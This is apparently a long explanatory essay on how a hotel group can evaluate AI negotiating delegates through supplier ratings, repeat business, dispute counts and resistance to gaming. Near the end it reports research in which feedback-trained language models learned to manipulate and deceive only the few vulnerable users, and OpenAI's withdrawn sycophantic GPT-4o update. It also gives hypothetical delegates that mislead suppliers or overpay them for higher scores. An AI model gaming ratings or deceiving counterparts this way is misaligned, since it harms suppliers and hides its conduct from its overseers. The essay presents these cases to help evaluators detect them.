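The AI's 5.9 has almost no influence on the result, and its leniency cancels out entirely. The AI ratings make the result more precise. Under these assumptions, the 50 human answers and 400 AI ratings together are worth about as much as 70 human answers alone. A million AI ratings would only raise that to 75, because the correlation between AI and human ratings limits the gain. Since an owner's time is expensive and an AI rating costs next to nothing, the equivalent of 20 extra human answers is worth having, but the first 50 are still necessary.

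The evaluator has to correct each delegate's ratings separately. If AI agents give one delegate 6.1 and another 5.6, while the owners give them 4.9 and 5.3, applying the same correction to both would still rank the first delegate higher, though the owners rated the second higher. When the laundry's agent moves to a new model or the owner rewrites its instructions, the gap between the agent's ratings and the owner's may change, so the evaluator needs ratings from a new sample of owners.

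## Willingness to deal again and actual repeat business

If a survey asks the laundry's owner whether she would negotiate with the hotel group again, she may well say yes, since the answer doesn't commit her to anything. When the contract runs out a year later, she might turn down a hospital offering the same money and bid for the hotel group's sheets again. Or she might bid because no hospital has called and the hotel group is her only large customer. An evaluator could record all three as "willing to deal again", but only turning down the hospital is good evidence of goodwill.

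### What people say they will do

*Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2014) reviews 60 years of market research comparing what people say they will buy with what they then buy, and concludes that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. The gap between stated intention and behavior may be wider for a supplier, because she is answering a customer she wants to keep. Negotiation studies often measure only whether people say they want to deal again, as Curhan and colleagues did in their two-round study.

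A hotel group can measure the gap between its suppliers' stated willingness to deal again and their actual repeat business. Suppose 80 out of 100 suppliers say they would deal again, and 60 of those 80 do. Of the 20 who say they wouldn't, 8 come back anyway. The return rate is then 75% for suppliers who said yes and 40% for those who said no. At those rates, if another delegate got 90 yeses instead of 80, the group could expect the share of suppliers who return to rise by only 3.5 points, from 68% to 71.5%.

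Asking the question can also change what people do. In a 2006 experiment by Williams, Block and Fitzsimons, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%, though some may have reported more exercise without doing more. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz found in 2005 that intentions predicted purchases better among consumers who had answered a survey than among similar consumers who hadn't. So the 75% above may be too high for suppliers who weren't asked. To check, the hotel group can leave the question out of the survey for a random half of its suppliers and compare how many in each half return.

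### Why people stay away

Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, propose that people keep a running emotional account with everyone they deal with. Gains leave them grateful and losses leave them angry, and these feelings later affect how generous they are towards that person. To test this, the researchers told 82 students that somebody else in the room was dividing $5 with them, but a computer actually gave each student either $2.60 or 10 cents. The students then made an opening offer in a negotiation over a job, some to the supposed divider and some to a stranger. The earlier split changed their feelings and their opening demands. In a second study, these emotional accounts also affected how people carried out their agreements.

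Mislin and colleagues also suggest that people would rather recover a loss from whoever caused it than make the same gain with somebody new. If that's right, a supplier who feels cheated may come back to recover her money, and an evaluator who only counts returns would classify her as loyal. The evaluator should therefore also look at her opening demand. An owner who returns asking for $115,000, for example, may be trying to recover a loss.

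People also respond to how an automated negotiator treated them in earlier deals. In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch had people negotiate five times with an automated agent. Some versions of the agent asked for a favour now in return for one later. Asking helped people find deals that were better for the two sides together, even when the agent never repaid the favour. But people withheld the extra value from agents that broke their promises, and the agents that kept their promises earned the most.

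### Anger now, consequences later

A fair test of loyalty offers people the same pay elsewhere. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna, Mislin, Kong and Bottom, 2016), which examines the effects of faking anger, includes an experiment with such a test. *Using psychological negotiating tricks can blowback on you* (2016), a blog's reprint of a British Psychological Society digest, gives the details. The researchers asked 140 people to imagine negotiating the pay for a freelance job by message. The employer's messages followed a neutral, friendly or angry script ("this is really getting on my nerves"). Most people accepted the final offer of $25 whatever the tone. Then a different employer offered $25 for the same kind of work. More than half of those who had received angry messages switched, compared with 17% of the others, and the less people trusted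 the first employer, the more likely they were to switch.

A count of deals would not have shown anything wrong with the angry employer. The job was imaginary and participants lost nothing by leaving it, so a real laundry would probably be slower to leave. The 17% left an employer that had done nothing to offend them. In later experiments with real pairs of students and real money, candidates who had faced an angry employer were less willing to invest money with that person afterwards, and still were a day later.

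A supplier can also renew a contract but put less effort into the work. *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, by Jang and Bottom, describes an experiment in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a software package, and the seller then chose privately how much effort to put into it. Spending 5,000 points gave the project a 50% chance of high quality, and spending 8,500 gave it 80%. A good package was worth 30,000 points to the buyer and a poor one 10,000, so a seller who did the minimum saved 3,500 points and left the buyer 6,000 worse off on average. Buyers learned whether the project had succeeded but not how hard the seller had tried. When buyers had expressed anger, sellers generally trusted them less, the implementation was worse, and the angry buyers ended up with less. In the hotel group's case, the laundry might renew and wash every sheet the contract mentions but be closed on the Sunday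 of the next wedding, and a repeat-business rate would still count that as a success.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from human negotiators and may not fully carry over to an AI delegate. Earlier experiments, many of them with scripted programs, found that showing anger won concessions, though *Anger Expression in Negotiation* notes that it also made people less satisfied and less willing to negotiate with the same partner again. Jang and Bottom found no significant concessions when both sides were people with cash at stake. An AI delegate may not gain from anger as the scripted programs did, even though it resembles them. Jang and Bottom cite evidence that anger works only if its target believes it is sincere, and a supplier who knows she is dealing with software has little reason to believe that.

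Human negotiators also feel guilty after expressing anger. Washington University in St. Louis' *It doesn't pay to play angry when negotiating* describes a follow-up where people who had expressed anger returned the next day to divide a new $50. They gave an average of $27.70 to the person they had been angry with, compared with $17.78 to a counterpart who hadn't been the target of anger. An AI negotiator that isn't instructed to make amends presumably won't, so the human studies may understate the lasting damage.

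### Tactics that come to light later

The people in these anger experiments knew at once how the other side had treated them, but a misleading statement can go unnoticed for months. Suppose the delegate truthfully tells the laundry's owner that it has quotes from three other laundries, but doesn't mention that all three are higher than hers. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, they found that palterers tended to claim more value than honest negotiators, but also ran a greater risk of impasse and of harm to their reputations. Palterers considered themselves more ethical than liars, but the people they had misled, once they found out, judged palterers and liars almost equally harshly. They also thought worse of a misleading answer to a direct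 question than of an unprompted misleading statement.

The owner might give the delegate a 6 the next morning and another 6 after three months, then meet one of the three rivals at a trade fair in month seven and learn that the delegate had misrepresented the rival quotes. Neither survey could have recorded this grievance because the owner didn't have it yet. But the evaluator can compare what the delegate said about rival quotes with the quotes themselves, flag the misleading cases, and check later whether those suppliers returned.

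A human negotiator's lie can end a relationship even if nobody discovers it. Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray, in *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, found that people who had lied without getting caught felt guilty, enjoyed the negotiation less and were less likely to choose the same counterpart again. If the purchasing manager has misled a supplier, he may be the one who stops doing business with them. An evaluator who compares his repeat business with the delegate's therefore has to record which side let the relationship lapse.

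### Working out the rate

A repeat-business rate is the number of counterparts who came back, divided by the number who could have. Most of the difficulty is in deciding who could have. Suppose the hotel group has used two delegates:

| | Delegate X | Delegate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparts | 200 | 200 |
| Had an occasion to return | 120 | 180 |
| Returned | 84 | 108 |
| Returned, as a share of all | 42% | 54% |
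| Returned, as a share of those with an occasion | 70% | 60% |

Y has the higher repeat rate if the group divides by all 200 counterparts, but X has the higher rate if it divides only by those who had an occasion to deal again. The second comparison, 70% for X against 60% for Y, is fairer. A roofer who has just replaced the hotel's roof won't have another chance to work on it for decades, so his absence is not evidence about the delegate. With these numbers, though, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 21 points.

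Only 120 of X's suppliers had an occasion to deal again, compared with 180 of Y's. If the hotel group assigned suppliers at random, a gap that wide is almost certainly not chance, and the delegate may have caused it. X may have signed two-year contracts where Y signed one-year contracts, which is harmless. Or some of X's suppliers may have asked the group to stop sending them invitations, and a clerk deleted them from the list. If just 20 of the 80 suppliers without an occasion did so, counting them as refusals would lower X's rate to 84 out of 140, or 60%, the same as Y's.

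The group can prevent this by listing the contracts it expects to offer, and the suppliers it will invite, before either delegate sends a message. A listed supplier who later asks not to hear from the group then counts as having had a chance to deal again and refused it. For yearly contracts, the group might follow each supplier for fifteen months to allow for late renewals.

The evaluator should also send the invitations itself, whatever the delegate thinks of the supplier. Otherwise a supplier the hotel group dropped looks the same as one who chose not to return. A bid should count as a return even if it loses on price, since the supplier was willing to deal. The evaluator should record automatic renewals separately, since nobody had to think about them. It should also keep a separate count of suppliers who get in touch without an invitation, which is a rather better sign than replying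 to one. It should count suppliers, not orders, or one bakery that delivers every morning will dominate the count.

Some suppliers' follow-up periods won't have ended when the evaluator wants an answer. Suppose 100 suppliers of cleaning goods can bid for new orders at any time, and the group wants to know how many return within a year. Twenty return in the first six months. Thirty of the 80 who haven't returned negotiated so recently that the group has watched them for only six months. The group watches the other 50 for the full year, and 20 of them return in the second half.

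Counting the 30 as lost gives 40 returns out of 100, or 40%, which is too low because some of them will still come back. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, which is too high, because it drops recent suppliers who are slow to return and keeps recent suppliers who were quick. *Survival analysis* uses each supplier for as long as the group has watched her. In the first half-year, 80% stayed away. Of those the group was still watching in the second half, 30 out of 50, or 60%, stayed away. The share that returns within a year is therefore

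$$1-0.80\times 0.60=0.52$$

In practice the evaluator would use weeks or months instead of half-years. The method assumes that recent suppliers will behave like earlier ones, which is doubtful if somebody changed the delegate's instructions in between. Suppliers who go out of business need separate treatment, because they won't deal again however long the evaluator waits.

### Suppliers who can't leave

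Delegate X's 70% may still owe a lot to suppliers with nowhere else to go. Suppose the hotel group divides the suppliers who had an occasion by how much they depend on it:

| | Returned to X | Returned to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel group is the main customer | 64 of 80 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Several large customers | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| All with an occasion | 84 of 120 (70%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |

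Suppliers of the same kind returned equally often to both delegates. X had the higher total only because two thirds of its suppliers depended on the hotel group, compared with a third of Y's. If the group has to pick one figure, it should use the rate among suppliers with several large customers, because they were free to refuse.

A list of customers doesn't always show how dependent a supplier is. The laundry's owner may have bought a press that fits only the hotel's sheets, and would have to replace it to work for anyone else. An expense like this, which she would bear only if she left, is a *switching cost*. The hotel group may also have market power, for example because it owns every large hotel within driving distance. An evaluator can ask suppliers about both before the first negotiation, so that the delegate's treatment of them can't affect their answers.

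Market prices also affect repeat business. If hospitals start paying 10% more for laundry, suppliers will leave the hotel group however well the delegate behaved, so the evaluator should compare delegates over the same months.

The hotel group's own reputation also affects whether suppliers return. If it has paid every bill within ten days for eleven years, many suppliers would return after a negotiation with almost anyone. They may also leave a delegate that did nothing wrong if the accounts department starts paying late. With random assignment, the difference between two delegates' rates is still informative, but neither delegate is responsible for its whole rate. The purchasing manager's rate before the group bought any software is a useful baseline, provided the market hasn't changed much.

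Overgenerous terms can inflate a repeat-business rate just as they can a survey score, even with random assignment. If one delegate concedes $3,000 more than another to each of 100 suppliers, and ten more come back, the hotel group has paid $30,000 for each extra return. That could conceivably be worth it for a laundry that opens on Sundays, but hardly for a supplier of light bulbs. The group can also watch what happens when a generous contract ends and the next offer is at the market price, since suppliers who came for the money will tend to leave then.

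### When the delegate has already gone

Suppose a delegate antagonises the laundry's owner in March over a twelve-month contract. In September the hotel group replaces that delegate with a newer model. The following March, the new delegate sends the owner a courteous invitation, and she doesn't reply. The group's records now list a lost supplier under the new delegate's name and none under the old one's.

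The group can fix this by crediting each return or refusal to the delegate that conducted the *previous* negotiation. This requires a log of which model, with which instructions, dealt with which supplier. The group should also divide the old delegates' suppliers at random among the new delegates, so that the harm done by a clumsy new delegate doesn't fall on only one predecessor's record.

With yearly contracts, a fifteen-month period and a new model every six months, the group will be two models further on by the time it knows how many of a delegate's first suppliers returned. That is too late to decide whether to keep the delegate, but the result will show whether the survey taken the morning after predicted which suppliers came back, and so how far to trust the same survey about the group's current model. If the current model is a rewritten version of the old one, the old result may also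 be a fair guide to what it will do.

### Letting suppliers choose

Letting suppliers pick their next negotiator is a faster way to observe real choices. The hotel group could have each supplier settle two small orders, one with delegate A and one with delegate B, in random order, and then let her choose delegate A, delegate B or the purchasing manager for the main contract. She will be dealing with the hotel group whichever she picks, so her dependence on it, her special press and its prompt payments can't explain the choice.

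A supplier's choice of negotiator has to affect which one she gets, or it is only another survey answer. But if every supplier gets her choice, the friendliest suppliers may all end up with the same negotiator, which would make later comparisons unreliable. The group could tell suppliers beforehand that it will grant most requests and assign the remaining suppliers by lot. The test also needs a fair number of suppliers. If 60 out of 100 prefer A to B, the true share could still be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

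Suppliers will be tempted to choose whichever negotiator gives in most easily. To limit this, the hotel group can fix the price first and leave only terms such as delivery days and notice periods for the chosen negotiator to settle. It can also estimate in money how strong the preference is. Jang and Bottom used a choice experiment to calculate how much value negotiators attach to receiving an angry message and to sending one. Similarly, the group could offer each supplier a randomly chosen sum to accept the delegate in place of the purchasing manager. If about half accept at $400, a typical supplier would need roughly $400 to accept the delegate, and the group can compare that with what the delegate saves. Suppliers should also be able to decline both negotiators and take their business elsewhere, since some may already want to.

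## Counting disputes

A supplier who renews her contract may still spend the next year arguing with the hotel group about what it means. A count of disputes misses much of what goes wrong between two businesses, but it looks like harder evidence about a delegate than a survey score because disputes take up both sides' time and leave written records.

### From a grievance to a dispute

Suppose the delegate tells the laundry's owner that weekend washing will earn her a 15% surcharge, but the contract she signs doesn't mention it. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide what can happen next into three steps. In *naming*, she realises that something has harmed her, perhaps when she adds up the August invoices. In *blaming*, she holds somebody else responsible. If she only blames herself for not reading the contract, the matter ends there. In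 *claiming*, she complains to the hotel group and asks for the money. A dispute arises only if the group refuses, offers half, or delays so long that she takes the delay as a refusal.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, most potential disputes disappear in the early steps. Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only when they began to see their condition as a problem. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite this framework, describes the path as iterative, meaning that people may go back and forth between the steps.

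Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, estimated how many grievances get through each stage. They used a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US court districts. The survey covered problems from the previous three years, mostly ones worth at least $1,000. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 grievances, along with two kinds that departed from the usual pattern.

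| Stage | All grievances | Injury or damage | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 |
| Disputes involving a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 |

28% of grievances never led to a claim, and 37% of claims ended in agreement without difficulty. The rest of the claims became disputes, of which 77% involved no lawyer and 89% never reached a court. An evaluator who counted only lawsuits would have seen one grievance in 20.

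Injury and discrimination grievances led to disputes about equally often (201 and 216 per 1,000 grievances), but for nearly opposite reasons. Most people with an injury or damage grievance made a claim, and the other side, often an insurance company, usually settled without much resistance. Most people with a discrimination grievance made no claim, and more than half of those who did got nothing. Someone who saw only the dispute rates could easily think the two groups had been treated similarly.

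The survey left out business problems, so the shares for a hotel group's suppliers could be quite different. It also started with problems people had already noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

### Why a low count is ambiguous

If 100 contracts produce one dispute, the suppliers may be content, or they may depend too heavily on the hotel group to complain. The dispute procedure may also cost too much. If the contract sends every disagreement to an arbitrator who charges $2,000, nobody will dispute a $600 surcharge. The terms may also leave nothing to dispute, because the contract is for light bulbs at a fixed price or because the delegate gave the supplier everything she asked for.

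How the hotel group responds to claims also affects the count. If it pays every claim under $500 without argument, a delegate could misstate the terms every week and cause hardly any disputes. The group should therefore record claims as well as disputes.

More disputes can be a good sign. Miller and Sarat do not regard disputing as abnormal or necessarily dangerous to a relationship. An owner who trusts the hotel group may raise a problem in the first week, while one who doesn't may say nothing and look for another customer.

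### A rate for comparing delegates

A usable rate needs a fixed period, a measure of severity and a record of causes:

$$\text{dispute rate}=\frac{\text{total severity of the disputes within the period}}{\text{number of completed deals}}$$

For yearly contracts, the evaluator could count disputes in the twelve months after signing, and should include only deals signed at least twelve months ago. A dispute could have a severity weight of 1 if the two sides settle it themselves, and 5 if it needs a lawyer or stops deliveries. These weights are a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should choose them before seeing any results and publish the unweighted counts as well.

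The evaluator then sorts the disputes by cause. The surcharge dispute is about what the delegate said. If the owner and the group disagree about whether the late-delivery penalty applies during a strike, the cause is the wording of the contract. If the group pays the owner two months late, the cause is how the principal performed. The first two kinds of dispute count for or against the delegate, but disputes about late payment do not.

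Suppose two delegates each complete 400 deals:

| Cause of dispute | Delegate A, minor | Delegate A, serious | Delegate B, minor | Delegate B, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the delegate said | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wording of the contract | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| How the hotel group performed | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

If every dispute counts once, A has 14 and B has 26, or 3.5 and 6.5 per 100 deals. If we leave out the disputes about the group's performance and count each serious dispute five times, A has 16 points and B has 14, or 4.0 and 3.5 per 100 deals, so B looks slightly better.

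A dispute over the strike clause shouldn't count for or against either delegate if the group's lawyers wrote the clause and both delegates had to use it. A dispute about late payment may be the fault of a delegate that promised payment within ten days when its instructions said thirty. Whoever sorts the disputes should read the transcript without knowing which delegate produced it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

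*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a dispute that began with an AI system's answer to a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week.

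In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline still couldn't agree on a refund. The airline told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

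The cause is easy to assign because Moffatt kept a screenshot. But the chatbot's error led only to a claim, which became a dispute when the airline refused to pay. The ruling came 15 months after the conversation, so an evaluator with a 12-month period should date a dispute from the first refusal, not the ruling.

Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question, not negotiating, and a small-claims decision doesn't settle how a court would treat a delegate's promise to a supplier. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. A hotel group's signed contract could well include a clause that it replaces anything either side said earlier. The laundry's owner might then lose her claim for the surcharge, but she would still know that the delegate had promised it.

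### Purchases by AI agents

AI agents that shop for consumers could eventually provide much more data. A *chargeback* is a card payment that a bank takes back from a merchant after the cardholder disputes it. There appears to be no reliable chargeback rate for these agents' purchases yet. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, says that public dispute data for such orders isn't available and that the card networks have no separate code for them, so nobody can pick them out of existing records by code. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* cites a forecast of 24% growth in chargebacks from 2025 to 2028, but that covers chargebacks of every kind.

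Even with better data, the number of disputes would depend heavily on the payment rules. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, US rules for electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts presume that a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials has authorised its payments, even ones the consumer didn't intend. Credit card rules let consumers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and a consumer who just dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to claim that one of these happened. An unwanted pair of shoes could therefore lead to a chargeback if the agent paid by credit card but not if it paid by debit card.

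The rules are also changing. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* reports that by April 2026 Visa's public rules expressly covered purchases by agents, but Mastercard's public processing rules did not. The same month, American Express announced protection against registered agents' mistaken purchases, according to Fortune (2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as still to come, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* listed the company in November 2026 as the only credit card provider offering it. At a conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). If refunds become easier to get, people will probably report more mistakes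 even if agents make no more of them.

Chargebacks come from the agent's principal, the shopper, who disputes what her own agent bought. The merchant is the counterpart. A high chargeback rate would therefore mainly show that agents buy things their principals don't want. It would still matter for relational interests, because the merchant usually bears the loss and, according to Mondaq, can face penalties or lose its payment processor if it has too many chargebacks. A merchant that has paid for several of an agent's mistakes has good reason to refuse its next order.

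### How many deals a comparison needs

Disputes are rare, so a delegate can have a clean record by luck. If the true rate is $p$ and each deal is independent, the chance of no disputes in 100 deals is $(1-p)^{100}$. For a true rate of 3%, that is

$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$$

A delegate that causes a dispute in 3% of its deals has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 deals without one. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record over 100 deals is therefore compatible with any true dispute rate up to about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of deals, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 deals without a dispute.

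Comparing two delegates takes many more. Suppose one has a true dispute rate of 2% and the other 4%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the *power* of the test) and no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference between delegates that are equally good (the *significance level*). The number of deals needed for each delegate is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(0.02\times 0.98+0.04\times 0.96)}{(0.04-0.02)^2}\approx 1{,}140$$

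The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A hotel group with 40 suppliers on yearly contracts, divided between two delegates, would need 57 years to collect enough deals. With 400 suppliers it would need almost six years, which is still too long because it would surely have replaced both delegates by then. Larger differences take fewer deals to detect, and telling 2% from 10% takes only about 140 deals per delegate.

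Severity weights usually make the problem worse, because a few serious disputes can dominate the total. In the example with 400 deals each, A's rate was 4.0 and B's was 3.5. With so few disputes, luck could easily produce a gap of two or three points, so the group can learn almost nothing from the half-point difference.

The group can learn more from the same number of deals by counting problems before they become disputes. Miller and Sarat's survey found 1.6 claims and 2.2 grievances for every dispute. If those ratios held for suppliers, dispute rates of 2% and 4% would correspond to claim rates of about 3.2% and 6.4%, and the group would need roughly 700 deals per delegate. If it counted grievances instead, by asking every supplier whether anything had gone wrong, it would need about 490, provided they all answered frankly.

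### When one dispute is enough

Suppose a delegate has had one dispute in 400 deals, the one about the weekend surcharge. That rate is excellent, but the transcript shows that the delegate promised 15% extra when its instructions allowed no surcharges.

Here the single dispute is more informative than the dispute rate, because the transcript shows the delegate's behaviour directly and the rate is only indirect evidence of it. A human buyer who makes such a promise may have had a bad day, but a delegate that runs on the same model with the same instructions could easily make it again to the next supplier who asks about weekends. The same is true if the record shows the delegate stating something false, such as a rival quote that doesn't exist.

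The evaluator still has to check where the error came from. If the hotel group gave the delegate an outdated price list, the delegate may have faithfully repeated a false figure. To judge a promise, the evaluator needs a record of what the delegate was allowed to offer. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, expect payment disputes to depend increasingly on whether anyone can prove what the principal authorised. Mondaq recommends specifying the type of transaction, the limits on amount and timing, and how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left open.

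Some cases will remain unclear. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, though nobody told the agent that. One dispute like this, or one about the strike clause, is weak evidence against a delegate, and the evaluator should include it in the rate.

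When the breach is clear, the group should search the delegate's other transcripts for the same promise. Suppose it finds that the delegate promised the surcharge in 12 of the 400. Eleven of those suppliers haven't complained, perhaps because they haven't washed anything on a weekend yet. The group can write to them before they complain, and either honour the surcharge or explain the mistake.

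## How the measures can be gamed

The 12 suppliers who heard the delegate promise a weekend surcharge would probably have given it excellent ratings the morning after their negotiations. A delegate *games* a measure when it raises the number without improving what the number stands for. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the delegate may have picked up the habit in training. The vendor, the hotel group's own staff and the supplier can game the same measures, usually knowingly.

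### Good scores at the principal's expense

*Customers as Assets*, a book chapter on managing satisfaction, says that managers who care only about their customer satisfaction scores can raise them by cutting prices. Similarly, a delegate that buys laundry services can get better ratings from suppliers by paying them more.

The closest human example is a shop assistant who gives customers free or discounted goods at the firm's expense and without permission, which retailers call *sweethearting*. In 2012, Brady, Voorhees and Brusco found that sweethearting raised customers' satisfaction with the firm and their loyalty to it, but only because it made them more satisfied with the employee.

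An AI delegate has no friends to look after, so it won't have the usual motive for sweethearting, which is when a shop assistant gives friends unauthorized discounts. But a manager can enforce a rule against sweethearting, while a delegate whose instructions allow any price up to $104,000 breaks no rule when it agrees to $103,000.

This kind of generosity shows up when satisfaction and concessions rise together but repeat business stays flat. Suppose the hotel group's average contract price rises 3% in a year when market prices don't move, supplier satisfaction rises from 5.2 to 5.9, and the share of suppliers who return stays at 68%. The group has probably paid for the extra 0.7 points and got nothing in return. This is even more likely if the increase comes mostly from the SVI's outcome questions and the answers about trust in the group haven't changed.

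An evaluator can correct the scores for concessions afterwards, but the group can also limit the damage beforehand. It could set a target price for each contract, allow the delegate to spend up to, say, $2,000 above it on goodwill, and require a logged reason for any extra spending. "Supplier opens on Sundays at short notice" would be an acceptable reason, but "Supplier seemed unhappy" would not, because the delegate could use it to justify paying every supplier the extra $2,000.

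### When paying for satisfaction works

Companies faced this problem with employees long before they had AI negotiators. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt, 1994) presents a mathematical model of a firm that bases part of its employees' pay on customer satisfaction.

The argument starts from the fact that a firm may be more patient than its employees. Hauser and Katz (1998), in *Metrics*, point out that the employees' impatience is rational, since they have mortgages to pay and may have changed jobs by the time a future reward arrives. In the model, employees divide their effort between work with a passing benefit and work with a lasting one. Management can't easily observe how they divide it, and employees who earn a bonus on this year's sales will neglect the lasting work. Customers react to both kinds, though, so the firm can learn something about how employees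 spend their effort from how satisfied customers are. By paying for satisfaction, the firm rewards employees now for profits it will receive later.

The firm shouldn't pay for satisfaction alone. As the same three researchers summarise their result in *Internal Customers and Internal Suppliers* (1996), employees choose the efforts that maximise long-term profit if they maximise a weighted sum of satisfaction and sales, net of costs. For the hotel group's delegate, a similar reward would be

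$$\text{reward}=\text{money saved}+w\times\text{rating}$$

where $w$ is the number of dollars that one rating point is worth.

Suppose the delegate hears the laundry's owner out and explains each demand. Compared with a brusque negotiation, this raises the price by $300, raises her rating by 0.3 points, and brings the group $900 of extra benefit next year. Simply handing her another $1,000 would raise her rating by 0.2 points. The table shows how much each choice adds to the delegate's reward.

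| Dollars per rating point ($w$) | Hearing her out | Giving her another $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$150 | −$900 |
| $3,000 | +$600 | −$400 |
| $6,000 | +$1,500 | +$200 |

At $500 a rating point, the delegate does best by being brusque, which saves $300 now but costs the group $900 next year. At $3,000, it does best by listening and keeping the money. A point is in fact worth $3,000 here, since 0.3 points come with $900 of future benefit. At $6,000, the delegate comes out $200 ahead for every $1,000 it gives away, so it will keep giving until the price reaches the group's limit or the owner's rating reaches 7. Its best strategy changes at $1,000 and $5,000 a point.

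If the reward leaves out the money saved, no weight on counterpart satisfaction is safe, because even a small one rewards every concession. A hotel group that ranks its delegates by supplier satisfaction alone is using this reward, even if it doesn't think of the ranking as a reward.

In the model by Hauser and colleagues, the right weight depends on how short-sighted the employees are and how precisely the firm can measure satisfaction. Precision matters partly because a noisy score makes employees' pay uncertain, and Hauser and Katz note that employees will value a risky reward less than a certain one. A delegate has no pay at risk, but noise can still mislead the group when it chooses between versions. Suppose the group tries 20 versions of its delegate, gets 20 ratings for each and keeps the version with the highest average. Some of that version's lead is luck. At a reliability of 0.51,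 the best estimate is that a version that scored half a point above average is only about a quarter of a point better than average.

Hauser and colleagues also recommend surveying former and potential customers and asking how satisfied people are with competitors. The hotel group could survey laundries that have stopped working with it and laundries that bid without winning, and ask the owner how she would rate the hospital's negotiator. If she gives everyone a 6, her 6 for the delegate doesn't mean she was more satisfied with it than with the others. The researchers advise measuring groups of customers separately and weighting them differently when some can switch more easily than others or when their satisfaction is harder to measure. A supplier with several large customers can act on her dissatisfaction sooner than one who depends on the hotel group, so her rating probably deserves more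 weight.

These changes make the score a better forecast of future business, but they don't remove the incentive to buy a higher score, so the formula still has to include the money.

### Using a score to train the delegate

Hauser and Katz argue that every metric affects decisions, even one that a firm uses only to assess how it is doing. The firm promotes managers who do well on whatever it measures, and those managers ask their staff to raise the numbers. Staff often do this without being asked.

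Recording a score does not by itself change how software negotiates. If the hotel group files the owner's score of 6 in a report and changes nothing, the delegate will negotiate tomorrow as it did today. The score begins to affect the delegate when a developer uses it in training, rewrites the instructions to raise it, or keeps the best-rated version and deletes the others. An evaluator should find out which of these, if any, has happened before trusting a high score, because a measure is most informative about a delegate that nobody has optimised for it.

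Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, in this case approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to pick them out and behaved appropriately with the rest.

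The users were simulated and the models date from 2024, so the experiment can't show how often a current delegate would do this. But it shows why an average is a poor safeguard. In a group of 400 suppliers, 2% is eight. If manipulation raises each of their ratings by two points, the delegate's average rises by only 0.04, too little for anyone to notice. An evaluator who reads 20 transcripts at random has about a two in three chance of seeing none of the eight, and would need to read around 125 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is quicker to start with suppliers who gave a bad deal a high rating, since successful manipulation would produce that result.

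OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with ChatGPT, which millions of people used. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update made it flatter people excessively. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

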